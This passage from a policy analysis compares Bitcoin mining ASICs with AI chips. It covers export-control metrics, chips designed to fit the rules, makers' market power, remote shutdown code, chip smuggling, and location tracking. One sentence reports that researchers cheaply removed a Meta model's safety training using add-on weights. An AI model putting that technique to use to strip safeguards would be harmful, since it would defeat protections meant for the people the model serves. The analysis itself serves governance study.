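Google's share is probably growing. Broadcom, which handles the physical design and ordering of most TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026) reports a projection that 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026 will use custom chips. But Huxiu puts Nvidia's share of the market for chips that run models at 74% and rising. Bitcoin miners dropped graphics cards within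 a year or two of the first ASICs, whereas GPUs still provide about two thirds of AI computing more than ten years after Google's first TPU.

### How American rules score a chip

American export controls depend mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). Compute Law Blog gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step is two operations. Nvidia's H100 does 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many steps, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. A maker therefore can't change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format.

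Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100's area is 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added this measure in October 2023 because a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by wiring together many small ones, each below the TPP limit.

The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the control list. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records the change that gave the entry two paragraphs, .a for the strictest controls and .b for chips a little below the .a thresholds. The two paragraphs apply to data-centre chips as follows.

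| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

An exporter can sell a .b chip to China after notifying BIS, which may still require a licence. Consumer chips are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800. The late August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile still uses this entry, and requires applicants for AI chip licences to add up the TPP of everything they want to ship. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 changes as mainly concerning who uses the chips and where.

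BIS loosened the rules for some chips above the line in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse any licence to export such chips to China. They now decide case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The exporter must have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and exports of any model to China may not exceed half of that model's American sales.

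### Chips designed to fit the rules

Nvidia has twice designed chips to fit gaps in the rules. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had both a TPP of 4,800 and links of at least 600 GB/s to other chips. Within months Nvidia was selling the A800 and H800, which had the same processors as the A100 and H100 but slower links. These chips made up about a fifth of Nvidia's sales until BIS removed link speed from the test in October 2023.

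Nvidia then designed the H20, which went on sale in February 2024. It can do 148 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. It has the same 814 mm² of silicon as the H100, so its density is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The same computing power on a chip of less than 740 mm² would have crossed the density threshold. The density rule therefore kept Nvidia from making the H20 much smaller, and each one uses as much advanced silicon as an H100 for 15% of the computing power.

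| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Export to China, by these criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | over 20 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Below both limits, controlled separately since April 2025 |

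Nvidia gave the H20 less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but faster memory, and more of it (96 gigabytes against 80). A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, a chip has to read every weight from memory once and do about two operations on each. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights 48 times a second. An H20 can read them 57 times, which limits it to 57 tokens a second for a single user. Its processor could handle about 2,100, so it is idle nearly all the time, and the H100's is idle even more.

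A company serving many people can read the model's weights once for a whole group of users. With short conversations, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at around 37 users and the H100 at around 295, which gives the H100 a large advantage.

Long conversations reverse the result. For each user, the chip stores notes on the whole conversation so far and rereads them for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, these notes take up about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 16.4 gigabytes. Users can't share notes because their conversations differ. An H100 can read 16.4 gigabytes 204 times a second and an H20 can do it 244 times, both well below the rates their arithmetic speed would allow. The H20 is about 19% faster at this, however many users there are. AI agents that write software often work with inputs of this length.

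The H20 is still a poor chip for training and for reading a long input for the first time, because both are nearly all arithmetic. At peak speed it would need at least 47 seconds to read 100,000 tokens, compared with 7 for an H100. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimate for GPT-4, would take about 7,800 H100s or 52,000 H20s for 90 days if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. At Epoch AI's average prices for 2024, the H100s would cost $220 million and the H20s $640 million. The American limit therefore made training in China much more expensive, but did little to limit the use of trained models.

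Analysts cited by Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20 chips in 2024. These are equivalent to 150,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. An official estimating how much AI China could run would get answers that differ by a factor of eight, depending on the measure.

The United States began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, 14 months after sales began. This time the criteria included memory and link bandwidth. The chip had accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue while it was on sale. The United States relaxed its policy again later that year.

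The same problem affects how researchers measure the growth of AI. Jason Li of Epoch AI built the *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which rates chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. Using this index, Li found in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents therefore rose about 77% for each unit of arithmetic that a regulator might have counted.

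### Whether specialised chips are easier to oversee

Mining chips became so specialised that they had one use, and officials could describe them almost completely with two figures, hashrate and joules per terahash. Sastry and colleagues hoped for something similar when they listed quantifiability among the properties that make AI hardware governable. They were largely right about training on GPUs, since TPP reflects the H20's weakness at training quite well. TPP becomes a less reliable measure as designers build chips for particular parts of AI work.

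How inaccurate TPP is for a specialised chip depends on what the designer has improved. TPP captures gains that come from doing more arithmetic, because it measures arithmetic speed. Etched claims that a server with eight of its Sohu chips produces 500,000 tokens a second on a model with 70 billion weights. That would require at least 70,000 trillion operations a second, or 8,750 trillion per chip. At 8 bits, each chip's TPP would be about 70,000, more than fourteen times the strictest threshold.

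The HC1 would be much harder for the rules to cover. At 17,000 tokens a second and 8 billion weights, it does about 272 trillion operations a second. Multiplying that by the weights' length of 3 to 6 bits gives a TPP of roughly 800 to 1,600, so the chip would escape every threshold in 3A090, although it runs its one model far faster than an H100 can. It is debatable how BIS would count operations on weights that never change, because the regulators wrote the formula for chips that read their weights from memory.

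BIS can correct a measure, as it did in January 2026 when it added memory bandwidth to its licensing policy. But it counted only bandwidth to DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, and left out the SRAM on the processor itself. Groq's original chip reads its SRAM at about 80,000 GB/s, twenty times the H20's memory bandwidth, but it has no DRAM attached, so its bandwidth under the official definition is close to zero. It performs 750 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000. It would meet both limits for case-by-case review, although BIS could still refuse a licence. Cerebras's wafer also relies on SRAM, but its TPP would exceed the limit. So far, each correction has suited the chips already on the market better than later ones.

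A growing number of designers could weaken oversight in another way. Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* lists more than thirty, some of which build chips only for their own use, and a register based on sales might miss a chip that never changes hands. But the number of factories has grown much less. Nearly all of these companies depend on TSMC and buy their HBM from three suppliers, so officials can count the chips there. American rules already rely on this. They presume that a chip made with an advanced process is subject to control unless an approved designer or a packaging company attests that it is not, and since April 2026 designers have had to apply for that approval, according to *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*. Huawei, which has a separate supply chain, is the main exception, but Somala estimates that its output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign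 memory.

In-house chips may even be easier to track. Most TPUs are in Google's own data centres, and Google has good reason to know where they are. That advantage will shrink as Google sells TPUs to outside customers, which it began doing in 2026.

However, a specialised chip is easier to recognise. The 2023 exemption for consumer chips exists because millions of people use GPUs for games, so BIS has to decide when a gaming card is really an AI chip. TPUs don't need the exemption because nobody plays games on them. Mining machines are also specialised, so customs officers can look for them in trade data. But Nvidia has removed so much graphics hardware from its data-centre GPUs that they are already almost as recognisable as specialised chips. Most of this benefit therefore arrived before ASICs took any large share of the market.

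An official who recognises a chip also learns little about the models trained on it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* searched the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded open-weight models in May 2026 for signs of the training hardware, and found that few developers disclosed it.

The strongest argument that specialisation could help oversight is about chips that can run AI models but not train them. A government could let these chips spread widely, so that other countries could use AI, and restrict only the chips that can train new models. This would cost much less than restricting all AI chips, and it fits the argument that training is the easiest stage to regulate.

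Most of the chips that makers sell for running models don't qualify, though. Training uses the same matrix multiplications, with extra steps to work out how to change each weight, and a programmable chip with enough memory can do them, only less efficiently. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM that reads at 8,601 GB/s, more than the H200 on both counts, and being sold for running models doesn't prevent an owner from training on it. Running models has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and these chips are good at producing those attempts. A country that could buy only chips for running models could still use them to help with training, and might be able to do much of it on them.

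Only a chip with fixed weights makes the distinction firm. An inspector who found a warehouse of HC1s would know which model they ran, and that nobody could train a new one there. Yet even this chip accepts small add-on sets of weights, which let a customer adapt the model. Researchers used the same technique to remove the safety training from one of Meta's models for $200. The owner of a fixed-weight chip could not use it to create a more capable model, but might well be able to remove the safety training from the model it runs.

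The evidence so far suggests that specialisation moderately weakens oversight. Mismeasurement has already affected about a million H20s in a single year, while the designs that would make oversight easier are only demonstrations and announcements. The damage is limited because it mostly concerns running models, GPUs still dominate, and factories and memory suppliers remain few. If single-model chips became common, specialisation could help oversight more than it hurts, at least for governments more worried about new models than about the use of existing ones. Mining offers little guidance on this because it has no equivalent of training a dangerous new model.

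## The few makers of mining machines and the control they hold

Mining machines come from even fewer companies than AI chips do. In a Cambridge Judge Business School survey, 46 firms reported who made the machines they had as of June 2024. Weighted by hashrate, Bitmain had 82.0%, MicroBT 15.0%, Canaan 2.1% and all other makers 0.9%. Bitmain is based in Beijing, and MicroBT and Canaan also began in China. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. The total here is about 6,950, and a monopoly would score 10,000. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

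A government that wants to influence thousands of machine owners might find it easier to work through three makers. A maker can refuse to sell, and it can build machines that it still controls after the sale.

### How three companies came to supply the market

Other estimates of the makers' shares measure slightly different things. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan put the three companies' joint share at 95.4% of the computing power sold, as of December 2023, according to Unlock Blockchain. More recently, Senator Elizabeth Warren put Bitmain's share alone at 90% in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), citing a February 2025 Bloomberg article. The Cambridge survey counts machines in use, mostly in the United States, and could be fairly inaccurate for Russia or Central Asia. But Bitmain's lead dates back to at least 2017, when it took 74.5% of the revenue from mining ASICs,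 according to its 2018 application to list its shares in Hong Kong.

One reason there are so few makers is the cost of designing a chip. ASICMiner started in 2012 with about $160,000, but on the newest manufacturing processes the masks alone cost tens of millions of dollars. Suppose a new chip costs $50 million before the first machine ships. A maker that sells 500,000 machines has to recover $100 on each, whereas one that sells 10,000 has to recover $5,000, which is more than many mining machines cost.

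Large makers also have better access to foundries. Only TSMC and Samsung have offered the most advanced processes to outside customers in volume, and when capacity is short they have little reason to give it to a newcomer with one product and an uncertain future. Mining machines lose value so quickly that a maker that got its chips a few months after Bitmain had to sell its machines at a large discount.

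Skilled designers were scarce too, and the most successful challengers were led by people from Bitmain. Yang Zuoxing designed chips for Bitmain before founding MicroBT in 2016. Jihan Wu, who co-founded Bitmain, now runs Bitdeer, one of three newcomers that the Cambridge researchers mention as gaining orders. The others are Auradine, a Californian company backed by the large American miner MARA, and Proto, owned by the payments company Block. Orders from big miners give these firms a better start than most of their predecessors had, but in mid-2024 their machines barely appeared in the survey. Money and engineering skill have not been enough in the past. Intel, which has its own factories, announced a line of mining chips in early 2022 and discontinued it in April 2023.

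The three Chinese makers have begun moving some production to the United States to avoid tariffs. Bitmain started in December 2024, and Canaan began a trial in 2025 after President Trump's April tariff announcement. A Canaan executive called the trial exploratory because tariffs were changing too fast to justify heavy investment. The American plants assemble machines around chips from Asian foundries, and the makers still design the chips and write the software. The plants therefore reduce the tariff bill but do little for American miners who worry about their suppliers' control.

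### Refusing to sell

When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, nearly all new mining machines came from companies under its jurisdiction, so an export ban could have held back mining in the rest of the world for years. But the government left the manufacture and export of machines legal, and the makers exported more of them to miners abroad.

In October 2021 Bitmain stopped shipping mining machines to customers in mainland China and offered alternatives to those who had already paid. The halt was easy to enforce against one company, and it cost Bitmain little because foreign buyers wanted the machines. It does not show whether Bitmain would have obeyed an order that also closed its foreign market, since that would have threatened the whole business.

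In a Reuters report summarised by Unlock Blockchain, John Deaton, an American lawyer who specialises in cryptocurrency, warned that China could restrict exports of mining machines and disrupt the network. The disruption would probably be slow, because existing machines would keep running. The firms in the Cambridge survey expected to retire 11.1% of their hashrate in the second half of 2024. If they retired machines at that pace and could replace none of them, 89% of the hashrate would be left after six months and 79% after a year. The real decline would be slower still, because a falling hashrate raises the earnings of the remaining machines, which gives owners less reason to retire them.

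A ban on sales to one country would hurt that country's miners more than a worldwide halt would, because their competitors elsewhere would keep upgrading. Suppose a firm bought no machines after the end of 2024, when the average machine used 23.7 J/TH. In mid-2026, at a hashprice of $32, it could still pay up to 5.6 cents per kWh for power, which was more than the median price of 4.5 cents. By December the hashprice had fallen to $19.04, and the firm could pay only 3.3 cents. Withholding supply would therefore have taken nearly two years to push a typical firm into losses.

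The United States has exerted similar control as an importer. From late 2024, customs officers held thousands of Bitmain machines at American ports, and began releasing them in March 2025. Miners complained of delays and storage charges, but bought more Bitmain machines afterwards because no other maker could have supplied as many. This reliance on one maker made it easy for the American government to disrupt the supply of machines, but also made the disruption costly for miners.

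### Switching off machines after the sale

In April 2017, Bitcoin developers publicised code in the software of Bitmain's Antminers that let Bitmain shut the machines down. Every few minutes, each machine sent its serial number and network address to a server that Bitmain controlled. If the server sent back a refusal, the machine stopped mining. Bitmain said that the feature was unfinished and was meant to let owners disable stolen machines, as phone owners can, and it issued an update that removed the code. Nobody has shown that Bitmain ever used the feature. But the code had been in customers' machines for months, and because the connection had no proper authentication, other people could have triggered a shutdown too.

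If a maker with Bitmain's present share switched off every machine it had sold, 18% of the hashrate would remain, and blocks would take 56 minutes on average instead of ten. The next difficulty adjustment could be up to 78 days away, because it comes only after 2,016 blocks. Bitcoin's software cuts difficulty by at most a factor of four at a time, so blocks would still take about 14 minutes after that adjustment. Bitcoin would keep working, but slowly, and the machines' owners would replace the software on them as fast as they could.

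Many owners have already replaced the maker's firmware, the built-in software that controls a machine, because better-tuned firmware makes more guesses for the same electricity. The switch also removes the maker's easiest way of controlling the machine. In the Cambridge survey, only 44.4% of the hashrate ran on the maker's own firmware. The rest ran on firmware from other suppliers, such as Vnish, or on software that the mining firms wrote themselves. If owners of Bitmain machines choose firmware as other miners do, Bitmain's own software runs about 36% of the hashrate (0.82 × 0.444). That is still a large share, though only 31 firms answered the question.

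American investigators have worried more about the power grid than about Bitcoin. The Department of Homeland Security led an inquiry called Operation Red Sunset into whether anyone could use Bitmain machines remotely for spying or sabotage, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin-miner Bitmain Faces Federal Investigation Over National Security Issues*. Officials tested machines at ports and took apart chips and code. Bitmain denies that its machines can do this, says it has no ties to the Chinese government, and says it was unaware of the inquiry.

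If all of Bitmain's mining machines in North America shut down at once, electricity demand would fall by about 3.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. This figure is based on the Cambridge researchers' estimate that Bitcoin mining uses 138 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of about 15.8 gigawatts. It assumes that 30% of that is in North America, a rough share that Auradine's chief strategy officer gives, and that 82% of the North American share runs on Bitmain machines. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second, so a sudden drop of that size would be a serious disturbance, although it would be spread over several separate grids. A Canaan executive responded to this concern by saying that the machines are useless for anything except mining. That is true of the chips, but someone could disrupt the grid just by switching the machines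 off and on.

Officials have acted on these fears in only a few places. President Biden blocked a mining site near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in May 2024, after a government committee warned that foreign mining equipment there could aid surveillance. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee warned of vulnerabilities in Bitmain's devices and called their use near power plants or military bases an unacceptable risk. Neither Bitcoin Magazine nor Warren reported that the port tests found a working means of sabotage. The strongest public evidence of remote control is still the 2017 code, which Bitmain admitted and removed.

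In her letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 26 March 2026, Warren asked what the department was doing about Bitmain. She also asked whether its rules on risky foreign technology, which allow it to restrict products, could cover mining machines from companies under a foreign adversary's control. She raised a possible conflict of interest as well. American Bitcoin, a mining company that the president's son Eric Trump co-founded, had obtained Bitmain machines on unusually generous terms, pledging bitcoin instead of paying cash. Bitcoin Magazine reports that one deal was for 16,000 machines at $314 million, or about $19,600 each. American Bitcoin says that it follows strict security standards and that the machines pose no credible risk to the grid. Warren's complaint is partly political, but it shows a real weakness of control through makers. A government has to be willing to act against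 the company, and that may depend on who the company's customers are.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Nvidia went further than Bitmain had with its shutdown code by trying to restrict what buyers could do with a chip. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. Nvidia announced in February that a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum's mining puzzle and run it at about half speed, without affecting games. In May it extended the limit to new versions of its more powerful cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate".

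Nvidia also had a commercial reason. It introduced a separate line of cards for miners, without a display output, and hoped to sell each group of customers its own product. Miners mostly ignored the new cards, which brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

At first the limiter worked, cutting a card such as the RTX 3080 from nearly 100 million Ethereum guesses a second to about half that. At 2021 prices, each million guesses a second earned very roughly 5 to 10 cents a day, so the lost speed cost the owner $2.50 to $5 a day, which over a year is more than the card's $699 list price. Thousands of owners had the same problem, and anyone who solved it in software could give or sell the solution to all of them.

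Nvidia's limit on the first card's mining speed failed after about three weeks because of the company's own mistake. The second version held fully for about three months. By August 2021, mining software could recover about 70% of a card's normal speed, and by May 2022 it could recover all of it. By then most of the boom had passed, but Ethereum mining continued for about four more months, until September.

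Nvidia's limiter on Ethereum mining had some advantages that a limit on AI chips would lack. Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, was public and never changed in form, so it was about as easy to recognise as any heavy computing task could be. Training an AI model uses the same matrix multiplications as running one, so a limiter on AI chips would have to distinguish two much more similar tasks, and its mistakes would slow down paying customers. Nvidia did not have this problem with gamers, because games do not resemble Ethash.

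Other differences favour limits on AI chips. Nvidia had no legal duty to keep the limiter working, owners broke no law by getting round it, and the company made money from miners either way. A government could punish evasion, and a data centre with 20,000 chips has more to lose than a hobbyist with six. The limiter also slowed miners down for more than a year, and a delay that long may be useful in AI. Still, the case shows that a limit in software or firmware weakens in steps once many owners have a financial reason to attack it, and that a regulator should expect to revise it every few months.

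### Who controls the supply of AI chips

The AI industry has more chip designers than the mining industry, but it depends on only a few suppliers at the stages before and after design. The table compares the main stages of the two supply chains.

| Stage | Bitcoin mining machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Bitmain 82%, MicroBT 15%, Canaan 2.1% of hashrate in use (mid-2024) | Nvidia over 66% of computing capacity, Google second (end of 2025) |
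| Manufacture | Mainly TSMC and Samsung | TSMC for most, China's SMIC for Huawei |
| Advanced memory | Not needed | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | ASML |
| Home country of the leading designer | China | United States |

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at over 90% as of 2023. The last row of the table matters as much as the market shares. American miners rely on machines from a rival country, and their government can only block or inspect imports. In AI, the United States has authority over the main chip designers and works with Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where most of the other bottlenecks are. But no single government controls every bottleneck, and an ally that disagreed could leave a gap.

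Withholding supply should also work faster in AI. A company's existing chips don't become unprofitable when others buy newer ones, but they soon make up a much smaller share of the world's computing power. Li estimated for Epoch AI that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a company that had 1% of the total and could buy nothing for a year would end up with 0.38%. This would badly hurt a developer competing at the frontier, but would matter much less to somebody who wants to run an existing model.

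A chip designer can withhold supply only from customers it knows about. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia's chips, over possible export violations. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. This quick response to the request suggests that Nvidia can refuse buyers, but the inquiry was already months old by then. Nvidia often sells through server makers, distributors and resellers, so it may not know who ends up with a chip. Bitmain sells large orders directly to mining firms, and probably knows its biggest customers better.

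### Two cases that connect mining chips to AI chips

Mining has twice helped Chinese companies get advanced chips that American policy was meant to keep from them, or at least given an early sign that they could. The United States restricted purchases by SMIC, China's largest foundry, in December 2020, and SMIC has never been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made the chip in a Bitcoin mining machine from a small firm called MinerVa. SMIC had used a 7 nm-class process, two generations ahead of what many people thought it could sell, and MinerVa had been shipping the machine since 2021.

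A Bitcoin chip is an excellent first product for a foundry that is struggling with a new process. The MinerVa chip measured about 20 mm². If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the fraction of chips without one is approximately

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With one defect per square centimetre, 82% of 20 mm² chips would be flawless. At 814 mm², the size of Nvidia's H100, the figure would be about 0.03%, or three chips in ten thousand. Designers of large chips can switch off faulty parts and sell the rest, which raises the real figure a great deal, but miners can do this too, and they also tolerate wrong answers. A mining chip needs hardly any on-chip memory either, so SMIC did not have to master the dense memory cells that phone and AI processors require. TechInsights noted that the MinerVa chip left that question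 open.

A year later, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC, which now makes Huawei's AI chips as well. Making the mining chip may have given SMIC useful practice, but the only evidence is that the mining chip came first. SMIC had strong support from the Chinese state and would surely have pursued the process anyway. The mining chip is more useful as a warning, because mining machines are sold openly and can reveal what a foundry can make before its yields are high enough for larger chips.

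The foundry TSMC made chips ordered by Sophgo without knowing whose they were. Sophgo is an AI chip company affiliated with Bitmain, and Bitmain's co-founder Micree Zhan also set up Sophgo. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC matched the design to one that Sophgo had ordered, stopped supplying the company and informed the American government. Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei.

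The Commerce Department blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. The department accused the company of acting at Beijing's behest to help China produce advanced chips, according to the text Warren cited. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million TSMC chips through front companies. Each has roughly a third of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so together they would have equalled about 650,000 H100s if all had ended up in working processors. By the same measure, the million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 equalled 150,000 H100s. TSMC was still under investigation in March 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls.

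Nobody has published evidence that Bitmain's mining business took part in this. Mining had given the group experience in designing chips for TSMC's newest processes and a record as a large, ordinary customer, which probably made Sophgo's orders look less suspicious. Since January 2025, American rules have presumed that advanced chips are controlled, and one of the tests under that presumption is whether a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A 20 mm² mining chip at 7 nm has around 2 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, so a transistor count easily separates them. A foundry can check this without trusting what the customer says about the chip's purpose.

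### Checking where AI chips are

Controls at the foundry cannot track a chip after a legal sale, and smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips to China through other countries. Several members of Congress therefore want makers to be able to check where their chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who compared five kinds of check with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). These were in-person inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and methods by which a chip reports its own location. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only in-person inspections and a technique called ping-based location verification met all four conditions.

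A ping-based check times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

because the signal goes there and back. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a chip there could not answer in less than 38 milliseconds. Its holder can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. The check can therefore show that a chip is close to a server, but a slow answer may mean only that the network is busy.

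The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side, and real networks often add more delay than that. Officials could place more servers in such areas, or treat a doubtful answer as a reason to send an inspector.

The answer also has to come from the right chip. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, which someone with physical possession of the chip might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

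Cost is a weaker objection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only scheme would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends pings with a small number of follow-up inspections. Companies may already do something similar for their own purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Alphabet tracks the location of its TPUs to guard against theft. Bitmain gave the same explanation for its 2017 code.

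Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest American companies would pay for tracking while smugglers, who already hide behind layers of resellers, carried on. Feldgoise also expects smugglers to respond, but thinks tracking would raise their costs and show investigators where to look. Judging tracking by those effects seems more realistic than expecting it to stop all smuggling, which no existing control does. A chip that stops reporting its location would also give investigators a lead, provided that its registered buyer has to explain why. Tracking would do nothing about a Chinese company that rents chips in a permitted country, because those chips are where they are allowed to be.

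Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, now before Congress, in May 2025. A House version followed, with Representative Bill Foster among its sponsors. Before the bill appeared, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that Foster wanted rules for tracking chips and rules to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The second requirement would have resembled the Antminer shutdown code, but with the force of government rules. The later bill dropped it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites wording that rules out requiring kill switches or location-based shut-offs. The fund adds that companies would keep the location data and notify officials only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

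Tracking chips causes diplomatic friction even without a kill switch. *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in late July 2025 over American plans for location tracking and other alleged risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. This was almost the reverse of Operation Red Sunset, since a Chinese regulator was now suspicious of American hardware. Suspicion of Nvidia gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose Huawei, just as suspicion of Bitmain has helped Auradine and other newcomers make their case to American miners. A control that buyers can see may therefore gradually reduce the chipmaker's market share, which is what made the control effective.

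The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require some security mechanism on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the choices: on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, ping-based checks, or another method that the department approves. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and Commerce could address it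 when it writes the rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In December 2025, however, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. This makes the technical objection look weak, at least for country-level checks on customers who cooperate.

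By July 2026 the bill was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two other measures on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026). Negotiators were still working on it in mid-November, with a final text due in December. If it passes as the House committee wrote it, the requirement might not apply until late 2027, and chips already installed abroad would be exempt unless someone moved them. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, those older chips would make up less than 40% of it a year after the rule began.

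## Where the machines went after China's 2021 ban

In April 2021 miners in China produced 46% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate. By July they no longer appeared in the location records that mining pools share with researchers. No other government has shut down so much industrial computing so quickly, yet by February 2022 the worldwide hashrate was at a record high.

### From the first order to the recovery

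China had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017 but left mining alone until 21 May 2021, when a finance committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies* gives the aims as protecting the financial system and meeting energy and carbon targets. On its own website, the State Council stressed financial risk. The committee left the deadlines and methods to the provinces.

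Huobi, a large cryptocurrency exchange, stopped hosting miners and selling machines in China within two days, according to Fortune (2021). Over the next four weeks, the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining issued their orders. Inner Mongolia, which had drafted rules against new mines in February, published eight measures on 25 May. Xinjiang told miners at industrial plants to shut down on 9 June, and Yunnan threatened on 12 June to cut off miners' power.

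Sichuan acted last. Miners there had thought its abundant hydropower made them safe, as Barrett (2021) reported in *China is rationing hydropower*. But on 18 June the province told electricity companies to find the mines and stop supplying them immediately. The order closed 26 mines, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). Electricity companies were well placed to do this because they already knew who their largest customers were.

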